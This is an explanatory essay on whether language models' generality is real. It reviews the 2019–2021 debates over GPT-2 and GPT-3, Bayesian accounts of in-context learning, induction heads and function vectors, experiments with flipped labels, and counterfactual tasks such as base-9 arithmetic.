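# Whether a Language Model's Generality Is Real: Task Switching, Abstraction and Reflection

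## What is being asked when a text model is called general

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It writes by repeatedly predicting how a text will continue. Its basic training teaches it only to make these predictions, yet the same program translates, does algebra, summarises articles and writes computer code, which is why people call it general.

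Calling a text model general can mean two different things. The model may have acquired capacities, such as addition or translation, that work on problems unlike any in its training text. Or it may produce statistically plausible continuations and look capable because so many problems resemble ones that people have already written down. Researchers and bloggers have argued over these two readings since 2019. Much of the argument has been about three capacities that critics thought a text predictor must lack: task switching, abstraction and reflection.

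### How these models work

A token is a word or a piece of a word. In next-token prediction, the network takes in a text up to some point and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the weights so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) compares the exercise to autocomplete. After "The first person to walk on the Moon was", training pushes up the probability of "Neil". The probability of a whole text is the product of these single predictions:

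p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Here each s is a token and the bar means "given". To write, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again.

The context is the text before the next token, including any instructions, earlier turns of a conversation and the model's own output so far. For instance, "steep" is more likely to follow "The bank was" if the context is about a river, and "closed" is more likely if it is about a loan.

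A base model has been trained only to predict the next token. If asked "What is the capital of France?", it may well reply with another quiz question, because quiz questions often come in lists. Instruction training makes "Paris" the likely continuation. Developers train the model further on requests paired with good answers, or reward the answers that people prefer. Reasoning models are trained further still, mostly by reinforcement learning (strengthening whatever behaviour earns a reward), to write out intermediate steps before they answer. To multiply 17 by 24, such a model might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68 before giving 408.

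In-context learning means doing a task from instructions or examples in the context, without changing the model's weights. For example, a user types several English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French translation, then one more English sentence and an equals sign. The model then supplies the French translation. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model on examples of the task.

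### The argument over GPT-2 and GPT-3

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that had been trained on 8 million web pages only to predict the next word. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) tested it on tasks for which it had received no separate training. On a reading test where people score 89 out of 100, it scored 55, which matched or beat three of four earlier systems that had learned from more than 127,000 example questions. When the researchers put "TL;DR:" after a news article, the model produced something like a summary, and the summaries' score fell by 6.4 points when they left the label out. The model also translated some French, although the researchers had filtered non-English pages out of the training text and only about 10 megabytes of French remained.

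Most of these performances were poor. The summaries barely beat three random sentences from the article, and the French-to-English translations scored 11.5, compared with 33.5 for the best system trained without paired translations. The results attracted attention because one program had produced them all. Radford and colleagues also checked for copying. On average, 3.2 percent of the eight-word sequences in common language-modelling test sets also appeared in the training pages, and this overlap raised scores only a little. Word-for-word memory is therefore an unlikely explanation, but GPT-2 may still have relied on looser resemblances. Radford and colleagues reported one such case, in which GPT-2 often answered a question beginning with "who" by just giving a name from the document.

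Scott Alexander (2019) took the optimistic side in *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*, arguing that a network has to learn something about the Civil War or Middle-earth to predict text about them well, so modelling language involves modelling the world. He added that the brain is also a prediction machine, and that GPT-2's muddled stories resembled dreams because a dreaming brain predicts without outside input to correct it. *GPT-2: what does it mean?* (2019), a blog post from the following month, summed up Alexander's thesis as the view that all intelligence is predictive modelling, so general intelligence lies further along the path GPT-2 is already on. When a machine-learning researcher wrote to him that GPT-2 was only a statistical pattern matcher that blends up the internet, Alexander replied, in a line quoted in *Against LLM reductionism*, that the same was true of the researcher's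 mother. He was joking, but he was also making a serious claim that human thought differs from GPT-2's output in quality but not in kind, for which he offered an analogy but no test.

Sarah Constantin drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same samples in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019). One sample OpenAI had published was a news story by GPT-2 about the discovery of unicorns in the Andes. Constantin pointed out that it passes for a real press release if one skims it, but a careful reader notices that the scientist names the animals after "their distinctive horn" and that they have four horns in the next sentence. Later in the story, unicorns descend from a human and a unicorn. She concluded that style and evocative wording are enough to satisfy people who are not concentrating, so the impression of intelligence is poor evidence of it. OpenAI had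 also picked the samples by hand, so they made GPT-2 look better than it was.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who holds that minds need a good deal of innate structure, tested GPT-2 with questions instead of reading samples of its writing. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, Marcus (2020) reports that the model completed "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek", and did as well with Rome, Rio de Janeiro and Shanghai. It did worse with places that presumably appear less often on the web, giving "Creole" for Mykonos and "English" for Hamburg. When a prompt about a man from Delphi stated that Delphi is in Greece, the model answered Greek, Latin and "Coptic Arabic" on different trials. It also made counting errors, answering that two trophies plus one more made five and that four plates with one cookie each held 24 cookies.

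Marcus thought the model had learned that the name of a language, or a number, belongs in the gap, but had no stable knowledge of which one. He concluded that prediction is not understanding. Some of the variation between trials occurs because the program draws its words at random from a probability distribution and sometimes draws an unlikely one, but this hardly explains its failure on the cookie example.

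GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, had about a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2. OpenAI tested it with no worked examples in the context, with one, and with many. *A postmortem of my predictions about GPT-3 from 21 March 2019* reported that scores with many examples rose faster with model size than scores with none, especially in arithmetic, and took this as suggestive evidence of general reasoning ability. It also asked why a model should need fifty example sums before it adds, when one ought to make the task clear.

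In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), the blogger nostalgebraist said that people were misreading such results. The blogger granted that a perfect predictor of human text would need a large share of human abilities, but doubted that any affordable increase in size brought a model much closer to that. Testing a model by prompt, nostalgebraist argued, measures both whether it picks out the intended task and whether it can do that task. Larger models improve at both, so a rising score does not show how much each improved. The test can also hide ability, because a model trained to continue the writing of all sorts of people, many of them ignorant or careless, may give a wrong answer when a wrong answer fits the text.

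Nostalgebraist was even more pessimistic about abstract reasoning. After reading tens of thousands of samples from models of many sizes, the blogger saw that larger models stayed coherent for longer before breaking down, but saw no new kind of ability. In one GPT-3 plot summary of a Harry Potter film, Dumbledore dies and then appears alive in the hospital wing, after which the summary turns into a film review. Nostalgebraist predicted that larger models would get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but that little would result from it.

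nostalgebraist had dropped some of these claims by the time the draft appeared in November 2021. It had said that abilities grow smoothly with size, arithmetic being the one known exception, and an added note concedes that early results from a large collection of test tasks showed sudden jumps as well. Later models have overtaken the forecast about reasoning, as they have overtaken most of Marcus's examples. The debate is history as a description of what language models can do. Its question about what a correct answer proves is still open.

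### Real and spurious generality

A score alone cannot settle whether a model is general. In a comparison from nostalgebraist's post, several different students could get half the marks on a mathematics test. One has learned half the techniques. Another can do every problem but stumbles when a question is worded "solve for x" instead of "find x". A third is imitating a mediocre student and, after making a mistake, keeps repeating it. Each of these reasons for the same score supports a different prediction about the next test.

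A model's breadth can be interpreted in two ways, which are easiest to define by what each predicts. Real generality is success that carries over to tasks and wordings unlike those in training, because the model uses the rule or structure of the task. Spurious generality is success that depends on the task or its wording resembling training text, so the model fails when an experimenter removes the resemblance.

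| What the experimenter changes | Example | Real generality predicts | Spurious generality predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The cookie problem, retold with lamps and bulbs | About the same accuracy | Accuracy that falls, or jumps about between equivalent wordings |
| Convention | 27 + 15 in base 9, where a column carries at nine and not at ten | 43 | 42, the everyday answer |
| Task frequency | Sorting names from Z to A, a rarer request than A to Z | About the same accuracy | Accuracy that drops as the task gets rarer |

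Researchers call the base-9 sum a counterfactual task: a familiar task with one convention changed.

A model can be general and still make errors. Most people who understand base 9 are slower in it than in base 10 and make slips, so a modest drop in accuracy proves little. The kind of mistake is more informative. Random slips suggest that the model is applying the right rule badly, while a run of ordinary base-10 answers suggests that it is doing the familiar task instead. A failure on something rare may also come from a missing fact. Someone who has never heard of Mykonos cannot work out what people speak there, however well they reason, so "Creole" is weaker evidence than the 24 cookies.

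The definitions mark the two ends of a range, and a model can sit at different points on it for different tasks. *Against LLM reductionism*, an essay against calling these models "just" pattern matchers, describes a 2022 experiment by Lewkowycz and colleagues on a Google model with extra training on technical text. The model solved about half of a set of hard mathematics problems, and it did no worse when the researchers changed the phrasing or the numbers in some of them. That places the model well away from the spurious end as far as wording goes. The experiment does not show how the model would handle a changed convention, since a problem with new numbers is still the same kind of problem.

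A single network can also move along the range during training. The same essay describes how Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a very small network to add numbers that wrap round to zero at 113, as hours on a clock wrap round at twelve. For a long time it got the training sums right and new sums wrong. Then, quite suddenly, it got the new ones right too. The researchers looked inside the network and found that it had learned a method that treats addition as rotation around a circle. The result shows that training of this general kind can go beyond memorisation, but it doesn't establish that large language models do the same, since this was a toy network with one narrow task.

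### Task switching, abstraction and reflection

A task switch is a point in a single context where the task or the governing rule changes. For example, a user who has asked for ten French translations might then ask the model to correct the grammar of the eleventh sentence. A text predictor might have trouble with this switch because it has no separate input for the current task. It has only the context, which by then consists mostly of translation examples, and documents usually continue as they began.

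GPT-2's visible failures were mostly the opposite, in that it changed topic when nothing called for it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed "unnatural topic switching" among the model's faults, and Alexander noticed a battle with orcs turning halfway through into a scene with hobbits in Rivendell. A sceptic could say that leaving a task too early and staying on it too long have the same cause, which is that nothing except the text itself keeps the task stable.

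Abstraction is extracting a rule from particular cases and applying it to cases that look different. Next-token training rewards predicting the right word by any means, and a network can often do so from familiar phrasing, without any rule. Marcus gave GPT-2 the premises that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, followed by "Therefore". One continuation was that A is bigger than B, which repeats a premise as the conclusion.

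Reflection means examining one's own output, knowledge or internal state and acting on what one finds. A commenter on *Does GPT-2 understand anything?* complained that the model could not reason with whatever understanding it had. The commenter cited a sentence in which GPT-2 supported recycling on the ground that it does not help the environment, then ended up opposing it. Next-token training does not require a network to review what it has written. Each word it produces becomes part of the context for the next prediction, whether or not that word is right.

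Even in 2019, one result complicated this picture. GPT-2 answered only 4.1 percent of a set of factual questions correctly, but Radford and colleagues found that it was right 63.1 percent of the time on the one percent of questions where it gave its answer the highest probability. These probabilities therefore helped show when to trust its answers, but the researchers had to make use of them. GPT-2 itself still gave wrong answers, such as naming Montana as the state on Montana's western border.

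## How a model works out from its text which task it faces

Suppose a prompt has three lines: "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish", although "a physicist" would be just as grammatical and true. The prompt has no instruction to give nationalities, so the model has to work out the task from context, in this case the two completed lines. This step is called task inference.

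The example comes from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, in which Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) try to explain why next-token training produces this ability. They start from the fact that documents are coherent. A Wikipedia biography, for instance, usually goes from name to nationality to occupation, and a model that has worked out what kind of page it is reading will predict the rest better. Training therefore repeatedly rewards working out the kind of page. A prompt made of examples draws on the same ability, even though few real documents jump from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi".

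### A weighted sum over possible tasks

The account is Bayesian: it treats the task as unknown and updates the probability of each candidate as evidence comes in. Xie and colleagues write the prediction as an integral over "concepts". *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) gives the same idea as a plain sum, which in the terms used here is:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

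The sum runs over all the tasks the text might be an instance of. The first factor is the model's prediction given the task. The second is the probability of the task given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to the task's prior probability multiplied by the probability of the prompt under that task.

In a simplified case, the lines about Einstein and Gandhi could come only from a list of nationalities or from ordinary biographical prose, in which "was" is followed by the person's nationality only a fifth as often. Prose is much more common, so the odds before any examples are 9 to 1 against the list. If the lines are independent once the task is fixed, each finished line multiplies the list's odds by five, because it is five times more likely in the list than in prose. In this example, "Polish" has a probability of 0.9 in the list and 0.18 in the prose.

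| Finished examples | Odds, list to prose | Probability of the list | Probability of "Polish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 5 to 9 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 25 to 9 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 125 to 9 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

On this account, even unlikely tasks contribute a little to the model's prediction, so the model never has to pick one task and drop the others. Old examples also keep affecting the prediction after the user has moved on to something else.

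Xie and colleagues proved that, as examples accumulate, the model's weighing of possible tasks settles on the right one and its predictions become as good as they can be. The proof relies on demanding assumptions. The training documents must come from a mixture of hidden Markov models (simple random processes that move between unseen states and emit tokens), the model must have matched this training text perfectly, and the task must be in the mixture. Each example must also add more information about the task than the unusual transitions between examples remove.

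To see whether trained networks behave this way, they generated 1,000 artificial documents, each from one of five concepts, with about 10 million tokens in all. Small networks trained on these documents did better when the prompt contained more examples or longer ones. Extra examples did not help when every training document came from a single concept. They also did not help when the training text was random, although it contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. So the ability depended on training documents that differed from each other in a consistent way, not just on varied token sequences.

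The networks also failed on prompts from five concepts that the training documents had left out. If large models infer tasks only in this way, they can choose among tasks they saw in training but cannot take on a new one. However, the networks had trained on only five concepts, which gave them little to generalise from, and a large model trains on far more. Xie and colleagues suggested that a model might handle new tasks by learning operations such as copying and reordering separately from the content, then combining them in ways the training text never did.

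Real networks only approximate the calculation. The order of the examples makes no difference in the table above, because a product is the same in any order, but rearranging the same four examples in the artificial documents changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points.

*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found a more telling departure from good inference. In its prompts, a star before two words meant "give the opposites", a hash sign after them meant "swap them", and both signs together meant "do both", so the right answer to "* Rich Humble #" was "Proud Poor". Each prompt mixed examples of the two simple tasks with examples of the combined one. As the examples of each simple task rose from 2 to 30, the average accuracy of Llama-13B on the combined task fell by 7.5 percent, when the extra examples should have helped or at least done no harm. Most of the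 12 models showed the same trend.

The models often did only one of the two steps, and they did so more often when the prompt held more examples of that step. When the researchers changed the signs on the combined examples, adding simple examples had almost no effect, so the models were matching the query to examples mainly by the signs. A careful reader would have noticed that the query carried both signs, but the models behaved more as if they were choosing the step with more examples.

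### What researchers have found inside models

The Bayesian account describes what a good predictor would compute, but not how a network computes it. Most language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and revise the vectors layer by layer. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and researchers have identified two kinds that seem to matter for in-context learning.

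An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the context. If token A came just before token B earlier and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes how two heads in different layers do this together. The first adds to each token a record of the token before it. The second finds a token whose record matches the current token and copies it forward as a prediction. The rule works for any A and B, including random tokens that never appeared next to each other in training, so it is more than a stored table of common phrases.

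The opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book shows the effect. "The Dursleys" is four tokens long, and after induction heads have formed, a model predicts the last token much better because the same sequence has appeared earlier in the text. It also gets worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had always been followed by "Dursley" until then.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In those with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly, at roughly the same time as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. To test whether the heads caused the improvement, the researchers intervened in two ways. One-layer models normally develop neither induction heads, which need two layers, nor the improvement. When the researchers altered the attention mechanism so that a single layer could do what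 an induction head does, one-layer models showed the improvement and deeper ones showed it earlier. The researchers also removed the heads from small trained models, and in those made only of attention layers, almost all of the benefit from context disappeared. Their evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

Their measure was how much easier the 500th token of a text is to predict than the 50th. That is a long way from doing a task from examples. Function vectors, the second discovery, are closer to it. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for a compact code inside the network that stands for the task itself, and they found it as follows:

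1. They gave a model many prompts with examples of one task, such as producing antonyms, and recorded the average output of every attention head at the last token.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompts no longer showed any task, and the model's accuracy fell.
3. While the model processed a shuffled prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts, and measured how far the probability of the right answer rose. They repeated this for every head.
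4. They added up the average outputs of the heads with the largest effect, ten of them in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. The sum is the function vector for that task.

The researchers then added the vector to the network's internal state while it processed a bare word with no examples. Across six tasks, accuracy rose from 5.5 to 57.5 percent for GPT-J and from 8.2 to 83.8 percent for Llama 2 with 70 billion weights. These figures cover only words that the model got right when it had ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can bring out. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', GPT-J produced the antonym 0.3 percent of the time without the vector and 67.7 percent with it.

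The evidence is causal because the behaviour followed when the researchers inserted the vector. The vector had much less effect in late layers, which suggests that it triggers a procedure in the layers after it rather than containing the answer. But the tasks were simple and familiar, such as capital cities, plurals and French translations. The experiment shows that a model can carry a label for a task from one text to another, but not whether it can form a label for a task that is new to it.

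Yin and Steinhardt found in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) that induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly different heads. They disabled each kind in 12 models of up to 7 billion weights. Disabling function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on tasks with ten examples. In models above a billion weights, disabling induction heads while keeping the best function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as much as disabling heads at random. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, however, induction heads mattered more in all but the smallest models. Olsson and colleagues' finding therefore holds for what they measured, but it does not explain how larger models do tasks from examples. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads earlier in training, which led Yin and Steinhardt to speculate that learning to copy helps a model develop the more abstract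 mechanism.

Later results fit this division. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on synthetic token sequences, which reward copying, when their induction heads were removed. Removing as many other heads had little effect. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) extracts function vectors by a second method, using heads whose output on a task departs from their average behaviour. For language, the two methods shared only two of their ten heads, yet both produced vectors that transferred the task, with similar best scores. A task is therefore probably encoded across more heads than either list contains.

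### Recognising a task and learning one

A model that gets a task right from examples may have recognised something it learned in training, or it may have learned a new rule from the examples. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) call these task recognition and task learning in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. A model that could only recognise tasks would be limited to what was in its training. Both abilities lead to the right answer when the examples are correct, so researchers have changed the labels to tell them apart. In the usual experiment, the model sees labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, and then has to label a new item.

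| Labels in the examples | If the model only recognises the task | If it learns from the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Accuracy hardly drops | Accuracy drops towards chance |
| Arbitrary symbols, such as 0 and 1 | Accuracy near chance | Accuracy stays high |
| Flipped, so that good reviews count as negative | Answers keep their true labels | Answers flip as well |

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the labels in the prompt's examples with random ones. They tested this on 26 datasets, with 16 examples per prompt and six models, from one with 774 million weights up to GPT-3. Scores fell by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 for sorting tasks and 1.7 for multiple choice. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences did more damage, lowering several models' scores by 3 to 16 points. So the examples helped mostly by indicating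 what kind of text and answers to expect, and the models then relied on what they had learned in training. The labels still had some effect, as GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on sorting tasks when every label was wrong.

Pan and colleagues added the symbols and drew a new assignment for every prompt, so that a model could not rely on 0 usually meaning something bad, for example. With random labels, accuracy was about the same across model sizes and numbers of examples. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, beat chance by about 10 points with eight examples. With symbols, small models did poorly however many examples they had, while large ones improved with more examples. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did as well with symbols as with real labels. Recognition therefore seems to be present even in small models and to change little with size or more examples, while learning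 seems to require a larger model.

It is less clear how much the large models learned. Pan and colleagues conceded that a model might map the symbols back to concepts it already has, which would be an advanced form of recognition. For example, once a model has seen that examples with two labels are about sentiment, it only has to work out which symbol means positive and which means negative.

Flipped labels are a harder test, because the examples contradict what the model learned in training. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei and colleagues, 2023) used 16 examples per class and scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the flipped labels would score far below 50 percent. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 percent to 22.5, where perfect flipping would have given 9.7. Small models' scores barely changed, and the original GPT-3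 models fell no further than chance. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31 percent, but its instruction-trained versions did not fall below chance. Instruction training had made them better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", but also more reliant on the ordinary meaning of real ones.

These results are from 2022 and 2023, and developers have long since replaced the models tested. Newer experiments appear to conflict. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion weights with up to eight examples. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5 percent on sentences from film reviews when the labels in the examples were correct and 47.4 percent when they were flipped. It had stopped relying on the labels' usual meaning but had not learned the flipped one. Krishna Kumar concluded that examples refine what a model already knows but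 cannot redefine a label. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), by contrast, every model learned flipped labels on tasks that require understanding a passage, including two models with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights.

The tasks differed, and the number of examples may explain some of the remaining difference in results. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats each example as evidence that shifts a model's belief. On financial news with three possible labels, its formula predicted how much probability a model would give the flipped label as the number of examples grew and as the researchers pushed its internal state in either direction. The predictions correlated at 0.96 with results on data not used to fit the formula. The model needed far more examples to flip the labels than to adopt a persona.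 The Bayesian account predicts this because "positive" has meant positive in so much training text that the odds start out heavily against a flip, and eight examples may be too few to overturn them.

*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels, even with the largest number of examples tried. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the ability to recognize a task and the ability to learn one from examples compete during training, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

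### Extrapolation directed by the context

Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, draw on findings like these to take a general position between the two readings of generality. They argue that a language model extrapolates from patterns in its training data, and that the context determines which patterns it uses. In a base model, the examples in the context select the patterns. After instruction training, a plain request can do this. They cite experiments in which the tasks that instruction-trained models could do without examples overlapped heavily with those that base models could do with examples.

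Given the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a model answers 12, inferring that the rule is to add the numbers and then add one, even though 11 nearly always follows "8 + 3 =". This example is used to argue against the view that models merely parrot likely words. It shows that the model takes the earlier text into account. It is less effective against a sceptic who says that 12 is simply the most likely continuation of this particular prompt, since a language model's probabilities always depend on the whole context. But it does show that producing a likely continuation can involve applying an unusual rule to new numbers.

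Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues cite failures in unfamiliar settings as evidence against the view that models reason much as people do. GPT-4 found a valid plan for 35.6 percent of a set of block-stacking problems. When researchers replaced terms such as "blue block" with unrelated words without changing the structure, success fell to 0 percent without an example and 2 percent with one. Similarly, induction heads should copy any token equally well, yet models complete random sequences less reliably when the tokens are rare in the training text. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues say that such shortcomings persist in the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1, but the evidence they describe in detail is older, mostly from models of 2023 and earlier, so it only weakly supports claims about what models can do now.

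Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues say they would change their minds if a model applied knowledge to a new set of items where nobody had pointed out the generalisation. The training data would have to make memory an unlikely explanation, and extrapolation directed by the context would have to be unable to explain the success. The first condition is demanding but clear. The second is a problem because they set no limit in advance on how far extrapolation can reach, so a defender can redescribe almost any success as extrapolation. For example, they count models' ability to follow flipped labels as support for their position, because the models are completing the pattern in the prompt. If models had not followed the flipped labels, that would also have fitted the position, as reliance on training data. The position becomes testable once it predicts a quantity, for example that accuracy falls steadily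 as the relevant material gets rarer in training.

### Whether in-context learning is learning

De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, begins with a definition that can fail. It comes from computational learning theory, where a learner has learned a task if its error stays below some limit with high probability:

Pr[error(f, E) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

Here f is the learner, E is a set of new cases, ε is the largest tolerable error and δ is the tolerable chance of exceeding it. The condition must hold whatever distribution the new cases are drawn from, even if they are quite unlike the examples. A model that has learned to tell whether a string contains an even number of zeros should also be able to do so for strings with an unfamiliar mix of zeros and ones.

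De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine tasks of this sort, with up to 100 examples per prompt and 1.89 million predictions per model. The data were artificial strings, graphs and mazes, chosen to leave the model as little as possible to remember, which is also why other researchers invent languages. De Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5 percent of the items, so a model that had truly learned a task would score 95 percent.

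The best prompting method averaged 94 percent across the models at deciding whether a string contained "abcabb", effectively solving the task. The best averages were 63 percent for checking a route through a maze and 61 percent for checking whether one string was another in reverse, where guessing gives about 50 percent. For working out the balance of a vending machine, the only task without a yes-or-no answer, the best average was 16 percent. The substring and maze tasks are similar in theory, since both need a finite automaton, a simple kind of computing machine, but their scores were 31 points apart. Accuracy also fell as the test items became less like the examples. It fell most when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, which was otherwise among the best methods.

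Accuracy generally peaked at 50 to 100 examples, many more than the handful people usually supply. When De Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, the models did badly at first, but with more examples they became nearly as accurate as they were with the real instructions. The weighted sum explains this, because the instruction contributes only one factor to the probability of a task and each example contributes another, so the instruction has little effect once there are enough examples.

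De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning in the formal sense but is not robust, because models rely on statistical regularities in the prompt and generalise poorly beyond them. This standard of robustness is strict. The conventional learning programs that De Wynter ran for comparison also got worse on unfamiliar distributions in every task except the one about zeros, so failing to meet the standard does not distinguish language models from other learners. The evidence is also limited to four models from 2023 and 2024, none of them reasoning models.

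De Wynter predicts that reasoning models will score higher but will still be brittle when the distribution shifts, uneven across related tasks and weak on complex ones. De Wynter attributes the weakness to writing one token after another, which reasoning models also do, and not to any particular model or training method. If a reasoning model learned these tasks from examples and kept its accuracy on strings and mazes unlike any in the prompt, that diagnosis would be mistaken.

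## Tests that set the instruction against the likeliest wording

A model that gives "Paris" as the capital of France may be using a fact about France or adding the word that most often follows such a question. The correct answer does not show which. Most test questions have this weakness, because the true answer is usually also the one people write most often.

An experiment can test whether a model follows instructions or relies on familiar wording by using an instruction whose only correct output is improbable as ordinary text. For example, an experimenter can ask for a list of words in reverse order, where the correct result is ungrammatical. A model that relies on familiar wording will tend to turn the words into a sensible sentence instead.

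These tests need a definition of "improbable", because a sceptic can always call a correct answer the likely continuation of its prompt. Researchers address this by choosing a simpler measure in advance, such as how often a task or a sentence occurs on the web, and checking whether accuracy varies with it. No finite number of correct answers can prove that a model has a rule, but a correct answer is stronger evidence of one when the simpler measure predicted a wrong answer.

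### Familiar tasks with one convention changed

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took 11 tasks that language models did fairly well and changed one convention in each, while keeping the general procedure the same. In arithmetic they changed the number base. Take 47 + 38:

- In base 10, the right-hand column gives 7 + 8 = fifteen, which is one ten and five. One writes 5 and carries 1. The left-hand column gives 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 85.
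- In base 9, fifteen is one nine and six. One writes 6 and carries 1. The left-hand column again gives 8, so the answer is 86.

The March 2023 version of GPT-4 got all of 1,000 two-digit sums right in base 10 but only 23.4 percent right in base 9. When prompted to think step by step, it scored 98.2 percent in base 10 and 38.6 percent in base 9. GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 all stayed below 10 percent in base 9.

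A model could fail at base-9 addition because it ignores the words "base 9", so the researchers added a comprehension check that asked for the number after a given one. (In base 9, the number after 18 is 20.) GPT-4 passed 90 percent of these checks, so it could usually apply the convention when counting, but it still failed to apply it in addition. The result is less clear for Claude and PaLM-2, which passed only about half.

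Accuracy also fell in the other tasks. These are GPT-4's scores when it was thinking step by step:

| Task | What the researchers changed | Usual version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 in place of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Predicting what a Python program returns | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |
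| Judging whether a chess opening is legal (guessing gives 50%) | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | One matching rule reversed | 100% | 61% |
| Giving the coordinates of objects | Compass directions turned by 180 degrees | 98% | 9% |

The drops ranged from 16 points on the logic task to 89 on the compass task. On most tasks the models still beat chance on the changed version, and models that did better on the usual version generally did better on the changed one too. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting coexist, which fits the idea that generality ranges from real to spurious better than the idea that it must be one or the other.

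They also take the results on longer sums as a sign of memorisation. Going from two digits to four lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 98.2 to 83.4 percent in base 10, but from 74 to 9.1 percent in base 16. If GPT-4 added in the same way in both bases, the extra digits should have lowered its accuracy by similar amounts. However, there are about 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, far too many for the web to contain most of their sums. A procedure learned mainly from base-10 examples probably explains the result better than memorised answers do.

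### Whether the changed tasks are just harder

People find base 9 harder too. Wu and colleagues suggest that people would do worse under time pressure but could manage with enough time to check their work, though they did not test any people.

The changed task may also take more steps. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) breaks addition in base 8 into converting the numbers to base 10, adding them and converting the result back. The same method turns 47 + 38 in base 9 into 43 + 35 = 78, which converts back to 86. A model can make a mistake in each conversion, and models tend to make mistakes in many kinds of exact procedures. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports accuracies of 17 to 45 percent for written reasoning on tasks such as tracking permutations and simulating circuits, and 77 to 95 percent when the model used a tool for the computation.

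The scores in other bases suggest that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. Sums in base 8 need carrying at least as often as sums in base 9, and base 8 is further from base 10. Yet GPT-4, answering directly, got 82.3 percent right in base 8 and 23.4 percent in base 9. It also did better in base 16 (63 percent) than in base 11 (38.4 percent). Bases 8 and 16 are much more common in text than 9 and 11, so accuracy followed how common the base was more closely than how hard it was. Similarly, swapping north and south on a map hardly affected PaLM-2, possibly because some plotting software draws its vertical axis upside down.

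The remaining explanation is lack of practice, which Wu and colleagues tested by putting worked examples in the prompt. With 16 examples, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 38.6 to 88.4 percent in base 9 and from 60.2 to 99.9 percent in base 8. GPT-4 could therefore do far better than its first scores suggested, but it needed more than the instruction to do so. Its accuracy in base 9 was still 11 points below base 10, and the improvement was levelling off.

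### Likely and unlikely answers to the same task

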